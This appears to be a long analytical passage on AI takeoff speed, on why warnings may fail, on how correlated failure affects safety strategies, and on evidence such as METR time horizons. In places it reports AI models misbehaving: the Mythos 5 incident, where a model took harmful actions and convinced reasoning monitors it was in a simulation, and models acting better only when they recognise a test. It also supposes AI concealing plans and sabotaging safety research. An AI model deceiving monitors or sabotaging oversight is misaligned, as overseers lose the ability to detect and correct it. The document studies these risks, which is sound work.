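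### Why a warning may change very little

Even a long takeoff doesn't help if people waste the time. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn’t Change The Picture Much* (2022), Soares argues that the response to COVID-19 showed how governments behave after an unmistakable warning. In early 2021, he advised people in the effective altruism movement, many of whom worry about AI, to treat pandemic policy as a practice run. He thought that if they couldn't get the world to ban gain-of-function research, which can involve making pathogens more dangerous to study them, they wouldn't get it to coordinate on AI.

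He considered the pandemic case far easier than AI, where the commercial pressure is enormous and the argument that the technology could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. The disease had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and he described the economic interest in the research as "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it’s cool and might be helpful". Yet by 2022, he wrote, the people trying to change pandemic policy had achieved approximately nothing.

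Soares had some sympathy for the reply that these people were still young and inexperienced, and that governments might listen once they became senior advisers. But he thought anyone relying on this had to explain why sensible people would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021. In a fast takeoff, they would not have twenty years to become senior.

*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats the argument. It predicts that after a large and fairly clear warning, people might do little, respond unseriously, or respond in a way that backfires disastrously. For instance, a government could react to a frightening foreign AI by hurrying to build its own.

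A warning may also fail to persuade people who didn't already agree. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics said that a series of AI disasters killing 100,000 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%. According to the post, a disaster on this scale would probably need AI that could survive and copy itself outside human control, by which point it might be too late. If so, a slower takeoff would help only if some earlier warning could convince sceptics.

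### Fixes that hide the fault

Developers can also make a warning disappear without removing its cause. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning reveals a plan to break the rules. The model might stop making such plans or just stop writing them down, and the developer would see fewer of them either way.

Anthropic tries to avoid training on its models' written reasoning for this reason, but found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs. It also found that monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims about being in a simulation persuaded the monitors as well. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models in general are becoming harder to oversee.

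Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models. But the later models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the test can't show what they would do in a real system.

A longer takeoff doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse, because developers would have more rounds to remove the faults they can see while the others remain. The extra time would help if they also used it to develop better ways of looking for hidden faults.

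### When accidents have led to regulation

COVID-19 is only one case, and some people who replied to Soares pointed out that a government can be competent at one thing and hopeless at another. Governments agreed to restrict chemical weapons and the gases that damage the ozone layer, and they have kept the number of countries with nuclear weapons fairly small. One commenter recalled a researcher's conclusion that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. That explains the first two cases better than the third, but both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons and could pressure their allies. AI is profitable and nearly every large country wants it, so these precedents are only modestly encouraging.

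Accidents with ordinary technologies are more hopeful precedents, since people wanted those technologies too. In 1937, a poisonous medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people in the United States, and the following June Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and Congress created a new federal aviation agency two years later. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn’t Change The Picture Much* suggests looking at Mothers Against Drunk Driving, a group that campaigned for stricter laws after road deaths. The commenter argues that governments are more likely to respond when harm is sudden, could affect the decision-makers themselves and has an obvious remedy.

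These cases are evidence against the view that governments ignore warnings. But the deaths in the accidents were easy to count, and aircraft didn't become many times more capable while Congress was deciding what to do. A poisonous medicine is also just as poisonous when it is being tested, whereas an AI system might behave better because it is being tested.

Another reply to Soares is that warnings can work without governments, by convincing researchers that the danger is real and making it easier for people inside AI companies to get safety measures adopted. The events of 2026 support this reply more than they support hopes of quick legislation. Anthropic changed its tests and monitoring within weeks, though it only looked after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to.

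Governments might also respond faster if people prepare beforehand. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* notes that a crisis can create an opportunity for new policy, but that governments often adopt whatever is ready and looks easy. Congress could act so quickly in 1938 partly because lawmakers had been considering a new drug law since 1933. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that early writing on AI safety often assumed there would be no meaningful warnings before a catastrophe, and that almost nobody is working on how to respond if warnings do come, especially if they are ambiguous.

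Even if the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act never passes in its present form, it could give lawmakers a text to start from after a worse incident. But preparation can't remove the whole delay. The 1938 drug law had years of work behind it and still took about eight months to pass after the deaths. At the pace METR measured in 2026, AI time horizons would grow nearly fivefold in that time.

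## How a shared precondition changes the combined odds

Only one of the three routes needs to work for a good outcome. The probability that at least one works depends on each route's own chances and on whether the routes tend to fail in the same circumstances.

Nuclear engineers use similar reasoning when they protect a plant with several layers of safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this protection depends on the layers failing independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they fail in exactly the same circumstances, all ten fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard would.

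### A worked example

The probabilities below are illustrative, but even odds for each route is a reasonable starting point. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in his introduction to the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

Suppose each route has a 50% chance of working and the three are independent. They all fail with probability $0.5^3$, or 12.5%.

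Now suppose takeoff is gradual with probability 0.7 and otherwise fast, and ignore other possibilities. Each route works with probability 0.68 if takeoff is gradual and 0.08 if it is fast. Its overall chance is still 50%, because $0.7 \times 0.68 + 0.3 \times 0.08 = 0.5$. But the chance that all three fail is now

$$0.7 \times 0.32^3 + 0.3 \times 0.92^3 \approx 0.023 + 0.234 = 0.257$$

The routes fail together 25.7% of the time, about twice as often as before, although none of them has become less likely to work. Fast takeoff accounts for 91% of those joint failures.

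Each backup route is more likely to fail when the routes before it have failed. The first route fails half the time. When it does, the probability that takeoff is fast rises from 30% to 55%, so the second route fails 65% of the time instead of 50%. If both have failed, the third fails 79% of the time.

The shared condition also raises the chance that all three routes work from 12.5% to 22.0%. This doesn't help if only one route is needed, but it would help if the routes depended on each other. DeepMind's plan has some of this dependence, because in a very fast takeoff its trial and error depends on AI systems doing the safety work.

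The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Each route works | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25.7% |
| Chance of fast takeoff falls from 30% to 10% | 62% | 10.7% |
| Chance of fast takeoff rises from 30% to 60% | 32% | 48.0% |
| Each route's chance in a gradual takeoff rises from 68% to 90% | 65% | 23.4% |
| Each route's chance in a fast takeoff rises from 8% to 30% | 57% | 12.6% |

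In each of the last two rows, every route's chance of working is 22 percentage points higher in one kind of takeoff. The improvement in gradual takeoffs raises each route's overall chance more, but it hardly reduces joint failure, because at least one route already works in 97% of gradual takeoffs. The improvement in fast takeoffs cuts joint failure by about half.

The chance of a fast takeoff also matters a great deal, and experts disagree about it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Four thought a "hard takeoff" lasting months, days or hours was likely, and one thought it unlikely. The others didn't necessarily address the question, and nobody from MIRI took part, so we can infer little from these numbers beyond a range of opinion.

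### More routes, and other things they share

Adding routes helps little if they all need the same thing. With ten routes instead of three, all equally dependent on takeoff, the chance that they all fail drops only to 13.0%, slightly higher than for three independent routes. Ten independent routes at even odds would all fail about once in a thousand cases.

A fairly weak route can therefore be valuable if it doesn't depend on takeoff. In the example, adding a fourth route like the first three reduces joint failure from 25.7% to 22.2%. Adding instead a route that works 20% of the time at any takeoff speed reduces it to 20.5%. Dung and Mai likewise conclude that, when setting research priorities, developers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the rest.

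The example assumes that the routes fail independently once takeoff is known to be gradual. This makes gradual takeoffs look too safe, because the routes may share other weaknesses. AI systems that are very good at concealment could defeat all three, even in a takeoff lasting decades, by passing developers' tests, sabotaging safety research and giving no warning.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of such concealment in a gradual takeoff, and each route works 85% of the time without it and never with it. Each route still works in 68% of gradual takeoffs, but the chance that every route fails rises from 25.7% to 37.5%, and fast takeoff's share of that chance falls from 91% to 62%. The more other weaknesses the routes share, the smaller the share of the danger that comes from fast takeoff.

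Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail. They marked "extreme or discontinuous" capability growth as a clear problem for four techniques and an uncertain one for a fifth. Dangerous generalization from alignment training, where a system behaves well in training and differently elsewhere, was a problem for six. They call the analysis exploratory, and techniques are narrower than routes, but the results give some reason to doubt that a slow, continuous takeoff is the only important shared precondition, or the most important one.

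### Who should care about takeoff speed

A pessimist might give each route only a 10% chance even if takeoff is gradual, and 8% if it is fast. The chance that all three fail is then 72.9% in a gradual takeoff and 77.9% in a fast one. Learning which kind of takeoff to expect would change this person's estimate by five percentage points, compared with about 75 points (from 3.3% to 77.9%) for the person in the original example.

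Takeoff speed is therefore a crux only for people who think the routes would work in a slow takeoff but noticeably less well in a fast one.

Some people hold views like the pessimist's, though they seldom attach these numbers. Max Harms of MIRI argues in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if capabilities rise fairly slowly. He points out that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their fictional scenario around an AI that can't improve itself much, to show that their main argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. On his reading, they consider current alignment work relevant to superintelligence but insufficient, and expect a decade of smooth progress to be insufficient too.

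Harms still favours policies that slow AI down, and thinks people would learn useful things from a long period with weaker systems. This is consistent, because the example doesn't distinguish between faster and slower gradual takeoffs. Someone might give each route a 10% chance in a ten-year takeoff, but a much higher chance if people went slowly enough.

Buck Shlegeris describes a similar division in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He agrees that if somebody built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would probably die. He sees two ways to get from there to the conclusion that everyone will in fact die:

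- Superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, because weaker AI systems won't have changed much by then or because it will arrive very soon.
- The world will have changed, with powerful AI available for some time and more experienced researchers, but the changes won't be enough to save anyone.

Someone who relies on the first argument should care a lot about takeoff speed. Shlegeris used to make that argument, before he began to change his mind about takeoff. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the second, which he rejects because he expects the years before superintelligence to offer many opportunities to reduce the risk. Knowing that takeoff will be slow wouldn't settle much between him and them, because they disagree about how much people could do with the time.

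People's views on these inputs also tend to be correlated, which makes the dispute harder for outsiders to follow. David Manheim's *three possibilities about AI alignment which are orthogonal to takeoff speed* treats alignment difficulty, takeoff speed and the time left before takeoff as separate dimensions. A commenter replied that difficulty and speed are correlated, because many pessimists expect a single discontinuity both to make takeoff fast and to break the methods that kept earlier systems under control. Pessimists also cite human evolution to argue both that alignment is difficult and that takeoff will be fast.

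This seems right as a description of what people believe. But it means a survey could find a close association between pessimism and expecting a fast takeoff, even if convincing pessimists that takeoff will be slow would do little to reassure them, because they might still think alignment is too hard.

### Cotra's single parameter

Ajeya Cotra makes a much broader claim about takeoff speed in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (February 2026), the essay that proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. Cotra writes, "This one parameter underlies a huge range of disagreements."

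Cotra says that a decade ago, people argued mainly about when AGI would arrive. Now even many who aren't especially worried about extinction expect AGI within ten years. She suspects they think AI will take much longer to transform the physical world, or don't expect a takeoff at all. On that view, automating science might speed up research modestly, or only keep it from stagnating.

She gives three examples of disputes that depend on takeoff speed:

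- A country with a six-month lead in AI could probably impose its will on everyone else if six months of AI progress were worth centuries of weapons research.
- Misaligned AI could more plausibly cause human extinction if it could easily develop an engineered plague and machines that let it survive without people.
- Slowing AI down would be more valuable if it gave people a year or two to adjust to the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with the technology of 2200.

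These examples are persuasive, and they show why someone who expects no takeoff can find the debate strange. But they all concern how much power AI gives its users, or itself, in a given time. We learn less from them about whether an alignment method that worked on one system will work on the next. Harms and Shlegeris disagree about the prospects for safety even when they imagine similar timetables, so Cotra's parameter explains disagreements between worried people and sceptics better than those among the worried.

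Some evidence also suggests that resolving a single crux closes less of the gap between opposing sides than its proponents hope. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 forecasters and AI experts who disagreed about the danger looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would do most to change their minds. The institute expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap. This is a reason for caution about Cotra's claim, though not a direct test of it, since events before 2030 might reveal little about takeoff.

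In an earlier essay, *Continuity Assumptions*, the researcher Jan Kulveit makes a similar claim about smoothness instead of speed. He calls people's intuitions about continuity one of the "top principal components" of disagreements about AI safety, using a statistical term for a combination of variables that captures a large share of the variation in a dataset. Kulveit means several kinds of continuity, including continuity in how general an AI's reasoning is, and says they could differ in principle but go together in practice.

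A principal component can be useful without being a single cause. Height and weight are correlated, so one number for "size" describes most people fairly well, but you can't tell from it whether someone will fit through a low door. "Takeoff speed" summarises people's outlooks well, but it could similarly mislead someone who wants to know whether a particular route will work.

In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, the AI forecaster Thomas Larsen calls takeoff speed an unclear concept that makes it easy to "smuggle in" other assumptions, such as that a slow takeoff means people have woken up to the danger or that alignment is much easier. He would rather discuss how far apart milestones are, such as automating coding, automating all AI research and automating nearly the whole economy. A commenter replied that the distinction between smooth and sharp progress had been one of the main cruxes in AI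 safety for about ten years, and that arguing over dates would turn a debate about how AI works into shallow forecasting.

Both have a point. Dates alone don't show whether an alignment method will still work after the next capability step. But the example at the start of this section gave all three routes a better chance whenever takeoff was "gradual", which is the assumption that worries Larsen.

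### Three quantities behind one label

The three routes depend, to different degrees, on at least three features of a takeoff: capability steps that aren't too large, enough calendar time, and intermediate systems that people outside the laboratory can see.

| Route | Capability step | Calendar time | Visibility outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Small enough for fixes to carry over | Enough to find, fix and test a fault before the next generation | Useful, because more users find more faults, but staff and testers can find many of them |
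| AI-assisted safety research | Small enough not to skip systems that can help and aren't yet too dangerous | Little for work that AI can speed up, more for slow experiments and human checking | Mostly unnecessary if the developer does the research itself |
| Warning signs | Small enough not to skip systems whose failures are alarming but recoverable | Weeks for a company, often more than a year for a legislature | Essential for public and government action, at least through disclosure of failures |

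Small capability steps are the only condition in the table that all three routes clearly need. A takeoff with large capability steps is therefore more likely to make all three fail together than a fast takeoff with small steps.

Each quantity can be favourable while another isn't. Suppose a company improves its systems in small steps over five years but uses them only for its own research and tells nobody about their failures. This takeoff could be slow and continuous, and the company could do plenty of trial and error and safety research, but governments would get no warning. Now suppose a different company releases every system to the public but multiplies its inputs a thousandfold between yearly generations. People would see each system and have a year to discuss it, but the next one might still be too different for old fixes to work.

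In a footnote to the Planned Obsolescence essay, Cotra says that in her fast case, AI's cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly throughout, even though physical technology would hardly change until late. People outside AI companies could experience a sudden jump, while researchers inside would have seen it coming for months.

For small steps to help, somebody must also be able to act between them. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* asked whether it would make any practical difference if an AI improved smoothly from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in 24 hours, instead of jumping there. Kulveit thought it would, because a developer with a fast enough automatic monitor could stop training partway. That might save a well-prepared developer, but a legislature couldn't act in that time. Another commenter doubted that the developer would know when to stop, since a misaligned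 AI might pretend that its progress had levelled off.

The combined odds depend on how closely the three quantities move together. If each route depended on a different quantity, and the quantities were unrelated, the chance of every route failing in the original example would return to 12.5%. If all three quantities always went wrong together, it would be 25.7%. If they went wrong together in half of all cases and were unrelated in the other half, it would be about 19%. The real routes don't divide up so neatly, because they all need small steps, but it still matters whether "fast takeoff" names one event or several.

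There is good reason to expect the quantities to go wrong together, because one cause could affect them all. Suppose AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up tenfold. A company that still builds a new generation every year would then take steps ten times as large, while one that keeps its steps the same size would have about five weeks between generations. Either might keep its best systems inside the laboratory, where they are most useful for further research. A company that knew this was coming could still choose smaller steps and disclose its failures, but it would have to slow down to give a legislature as much time to act as it had before.

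## What could make takeoff fast, and what has been measured so far

Takeoff could be fast if AI systems take over AI research and speed it up, or if somebody discovers a much better way to build AI and ability jumps before anyone has automated much research. Automated research would mainly reduce the calendar time available for safety work and for governments to act. A discovery could also make the jump in ability too large for old safety fixes to keep working.

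### AI systems that do AI research

Better AI software gets more work out of the same chips, for instance by letting a developer run more copies of a model. If those copies do AI research, they improve the software further, and the developer can run still more copies. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new improvement takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the number of copies doing research grows fast enough to make up for this.

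Google DeepMind's Shah and colleagues find a runaway loop plausible because of research on economic growth. They use an equation that Ege Erdil and colleagues applied to software in 2024:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, I^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of $A$, the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. On the right:

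- $I$ is research input, which is roughly the number of researchers, counting faster ones as more than one.
- $\lambda$ describes how much extra researchers help. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if they duplicate each other's work.
- $\beta$ describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast once software is twice as efficient.
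- $\theta$ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers, so $I = kA$ for some constant $k$. The growth rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta k^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The exponent is positive when $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or equivalently when the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, called the returns to research, is above 1. Growth then speeds up as software improves, even with no additional chips. If $r$ is below 1, growth slows down.

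Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}$ times as long as the one before. With $\beta = 1$, that is 87% as long if $r = 1.2$ and 115% as long if $r = 0.8$. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| | $r = 1.2$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 20.9 months |
| All ten doublings | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |

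Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. They take just under three years if $r$ is 1.2 and about ten years if it is 0.8, so a fairly small difference in returns greatly changes the length of takeoff.

The length of the first doubling matters at least as much as $r$. If there were enough AI researchers to complete the first doubling in one month, ten doublings would take about six months at $r = 1.2$ and 20 months at $r = 0.8$. Takeoff can therefore be fast by most people's standards even when each doubling takes longer than the last.

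The value of $r$ determines whether growth accelerates, but not how strongly. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $r$ is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the previous one instead of 87%.

In this equation, efficiency rises smoothly with research input, so the loop can make takeoff fast, but takeoff remains continuous.

### Estimates of the returns

Erdil and his colleagues estimated $r$ at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. Chess is convenient to study because programmers have kept unusually good records of their effort and its results. Taken literally, the estimate suggests that a loop in chess software would fade, but 1 is only a little more than one standard error above it. Their rougher estimates for several other kinds of software were mostly above 1.

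It's also unclear how much we can learn about AI research from chess programs. A chess program only plays chess, and its developers can test a change by running thousands of quick games. Researchers who train general AI systems often need much larger experiments, and their discoveries can make a system better at many kinds of work, including research.

In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, estimated what would happen once AI had fully automated AI research. Their central value for $r$ was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, but only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. MacAskill's guess of three to five years of progress in one year is close to the middle of their estimates.

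The range for $r$ includes values at which the loop fades quickly and values at which it is over in months. The result also depends on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, and Davidson considers his estimates of that limit especially speculative. A higher limit would make very large explosions more likely. These are reasonable attempts to quantify an uncertain question, but planning around the central estimate alone ignores most of the uncertainty.

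Forecasts became more aggressive in late 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple model of Davidson's now gives superintelligence in around a year, assuming that software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. This is roughly the same as assuming that $r$ is above 1, so the new forecast doesn't help to establish whether it is.

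### Experiments and chips

The calculation above treats research as labour, but AI researchers also need chips for experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experimental computing power matter about equally. Research input is then

$$I = L^{1/2} C^{1/2}$$

where $L$ is labour and $C$ is computing power for experiments. If $C$ is fixed and $L$ doubles, research input rises by only about 41%. Putting this into the growth equation halves the effect of extra AI researchers, so the loop accelerates only if $r$ is above 2. Both the chess estimate and Forethought's central one are well below that.

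But better software can also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If researchers can train a model of a given ability with half the computing power, they can run twice as many experiments of that kind on the same chips. If this effect were complete, $C$ would effectively grow as fast as $L$, and $r$ would again need to be above only 1. The effect is probably partial, because some methods have to be tested at the largest scale, and that scale keeps growing.

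The two inputs may also be harder to substitute for each other than this formula assumes. In the formula, enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips, which isn't true of research that has to wait for a large experiment.

Besides the software loop, which runs on fixed hardware, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe two wider loops, one in which AI improves chip design and another in which it helps produce many more chips. These could keep progress accelerating after a software loop had run out of computing power. They need factories and power stations, so they would probably take longer, be more visible from outside, and be less likely to leave people without warning signs.

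### A jump from a new paradigm

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues for a different kind of fast takeoff in his 2025 essay series "Foom & Doom". He expects superintelligence to come from a new approach that works more like the human brain's learning algorithms, rather than from large language models. He thinks a small group might discover this approach with fairly little computing power.

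Byrnes's argument relies partly on the brain as proof that such an approach exists. People learn from far less data than language models do, and humanity developed science and technology without anyone to imitate. He thinks the algorithms behind this may be fairly simple once somebody understands them. Until then, systems built this way may look unimpressive and get little attention from the public or most AI companies.

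Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive version of this new kind of AI to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. A team of 30 people could do that research in a year or less. If the algorithm also ran on modest hardware, a company that owned hundreds of thousands of chips could immediately run an enormous number of copies.

This would be fully discontinuous, because a small amount of extra research would bring an enormous rise in ability. It would also threaten all three routes, because they rely on intermediate systems that might never exist. AI assistants of the older kind could still help with safety research, but they would have little time to study an unfamiliar kind of system.

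The weak point in Byrnes's argument is the assumption that the missing idea yields almost all of its benefit only when it is nearly complete. New methods in machine learning have usually worked badly at first and have taken many people several years to improve. Even a moderately promising approach would attract well-funded companies, probably before it became dangerous.

That isn't absurd, since the first nuclear reactor, Yudkowsky's example, had this property. But a few examples from other fields don't show that intelligence works the same way. And although the brain proves that human-level intelligence is possible, it doesn't prove that the last stage of developing it in AI will be short.

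The two explanations of fast takeoff could also combine. If AI systems do most AI research, they will also search for new approaches and may find one sooner than people would. There is little sign of this so far, since the models tested in 2026 did much better at refining known methods than at inventing new ones.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and published its main results in 2020. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It found ten jumps that clearly represented more than a century of progress, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain.

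Nuclear weapons were one of the ten. The energy in a kilogram of explosive had risen slowly for centuries, then multiplied thousands of times in 1945. The first transatlantic telegraph cable caused a similar jump in the speed of messages between continents. Most ordinary improvements in the study were much smaller, and AI Impacts found no jump in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018 equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

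Large jumps are therefore rare, but not rare enough to dismiss. They are probably rarer than the list suggests, since the researchers chose some of the technologies because people suspected a jump.

The study also measured progress against time, not inputs. The steamship *Great Eastern*, another of the ten, was far larger than any earlier ship mainly because its builders decided to make it that large. An AI developer could produce a similar jump in the same way, and it would count as continuous by DeepMind's standard. Nuclear weapons needed enormous spending too, but they relied on a source of energy that no earlier bomb had used, so they are a closer parallel to Byrnes's new paradigm.

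### Emergent abilities

In language models, the debate about jumps has mostly concerned "emergent abilities", a term Jason Wei and colleagues used in 2022 for abilities absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On some tasks, including certain kinds of arithmetic, scores stayed close to chance over a wide range of model sizes, then rose sharply. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

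Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. More than 92% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, one of which gave credit only if the whole answer was exactly right. When they used scores that gave partial credit, the same models often improved smoothly.

A small improvement in a model's accuracy on each step can greatly increase how often it completes a long task. If a task has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time, because $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time.

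Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about many of the cases, and their finding should reassure people who want to forecast ability, but it is less reassuring about danger. If a model tries to escape from a sealed test environment, partial credit hardly matters, because the model either gets out or it doesn't. Developers can use the smooth measure to predict when a model will succeed, provided they know which steps the dangerous task requires and have measured them.

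Averages over many tasks hide these sudden changes, because different tasks change at different times. This is partly why researchers can predict broad benchmark scores fairly well from computing power, within the wide margin DeepMind reports, and still be surprised by a particular ability. The older results therefore support continuity in general ability much better than continuity in any one dangerous skill.

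### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, where length means how long the task takes skilled people. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results on a set of tasks, most of them in software.

From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled around every seven months (METR, January 2026). METR now estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold each year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that METR can check, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

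This is strong evidence that progress has accelerated in calendar time on the kind of work METR measures. It doesn't show a jump relative to inputs, since developers have also been spending much more. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, attributes part of the faster trend to the growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. Developers could increase this training very quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power. The analysis predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 as that share became large. Progress had not slowed by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

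The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

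The trend could also be wrong if METR recruited better people for the harder tasks, since those tasks would look shorter than they are and the models' progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

The hardest tasks have also been the least well measured. In the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) wrote that its choice of about 230 tasks could often double or halve a model's horizon. The November update added much longer tasks, which should improve measurement at the top of the range, but comparisons across different sets of tasks need some caution.

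### Models that landed above the trend

A discontinuity should show up as a model far above the trend, so the surprises of 2026 are relevant here. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, managed about five hours. In March, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had reached about twelve hours.

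If the time horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have grown from five hours to about 6.4 in roughly ten weeks. At the newer rate of doubling every 3.6 months, it would have reached about eight. METR's estimate of twelve hours is above both, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. This single estimate shows that Cotra's forecast was too slow, but it is too uncertain to show whether the model jumped ahead of the trend.

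Claude Mythos is a better candidate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step at Mythos, with progress at much the same rate before and after it. He thinks this explanation fails once one includes models that Anthropic has used internally but not released, because the record then looks more like a general acceleration.

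The public may have seen one large step where Anthropic's staff saw several smaller ones. Without reliable figures for the computing power behind Mythos, outsiders also can't tell whether it was unusually good for its inputs or simply larger. So neither surprise is clear evidence of a discontinuity or rules one out.

### Whether the trend reaches real work

Most of the acceleration so far has been on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no similar change on a fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models had to solve without external tools, although it had little early data for it. Reinforcement learning works best where developers can reward correct answers automatically, so progress on other abilities may not have sped up as much.

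METR's newer tests support the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its own researchers judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a particular concern for safety because conceptual alignment research depends on judgements of that kind.

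The technology writer Ramez Naam goes much further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google have released on their staff's use of AI. He calculates that benchmark trends implied a horizon of 26.7 hours in September at an 80% success rate, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply estimates of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

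The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting scores on another index into time horizons. METR's own tests in November gave about 27 hours at a 50% success rate, and the horizon at 80% is always shorter, so METR's measurements imply a smaller gap than Naam reports. Some tasks that employees give to AI may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

Even so, a large gap probably remains between benchmark and real-work horizons, and it matters most if it is growing. If real-work horizons were 133 times shorter but also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach the benchmark's present level in just over two years. If they grow much more slowly, benchmark trends are a poor guide to when AI could take over research. Four months of data from one company are too little to show whether the gap is growing, but they are a good reason not to treat time-horizon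 forecasts as takeoff forecasts.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR also had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic for more than eleven weeks between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed employees about 15 times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

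METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

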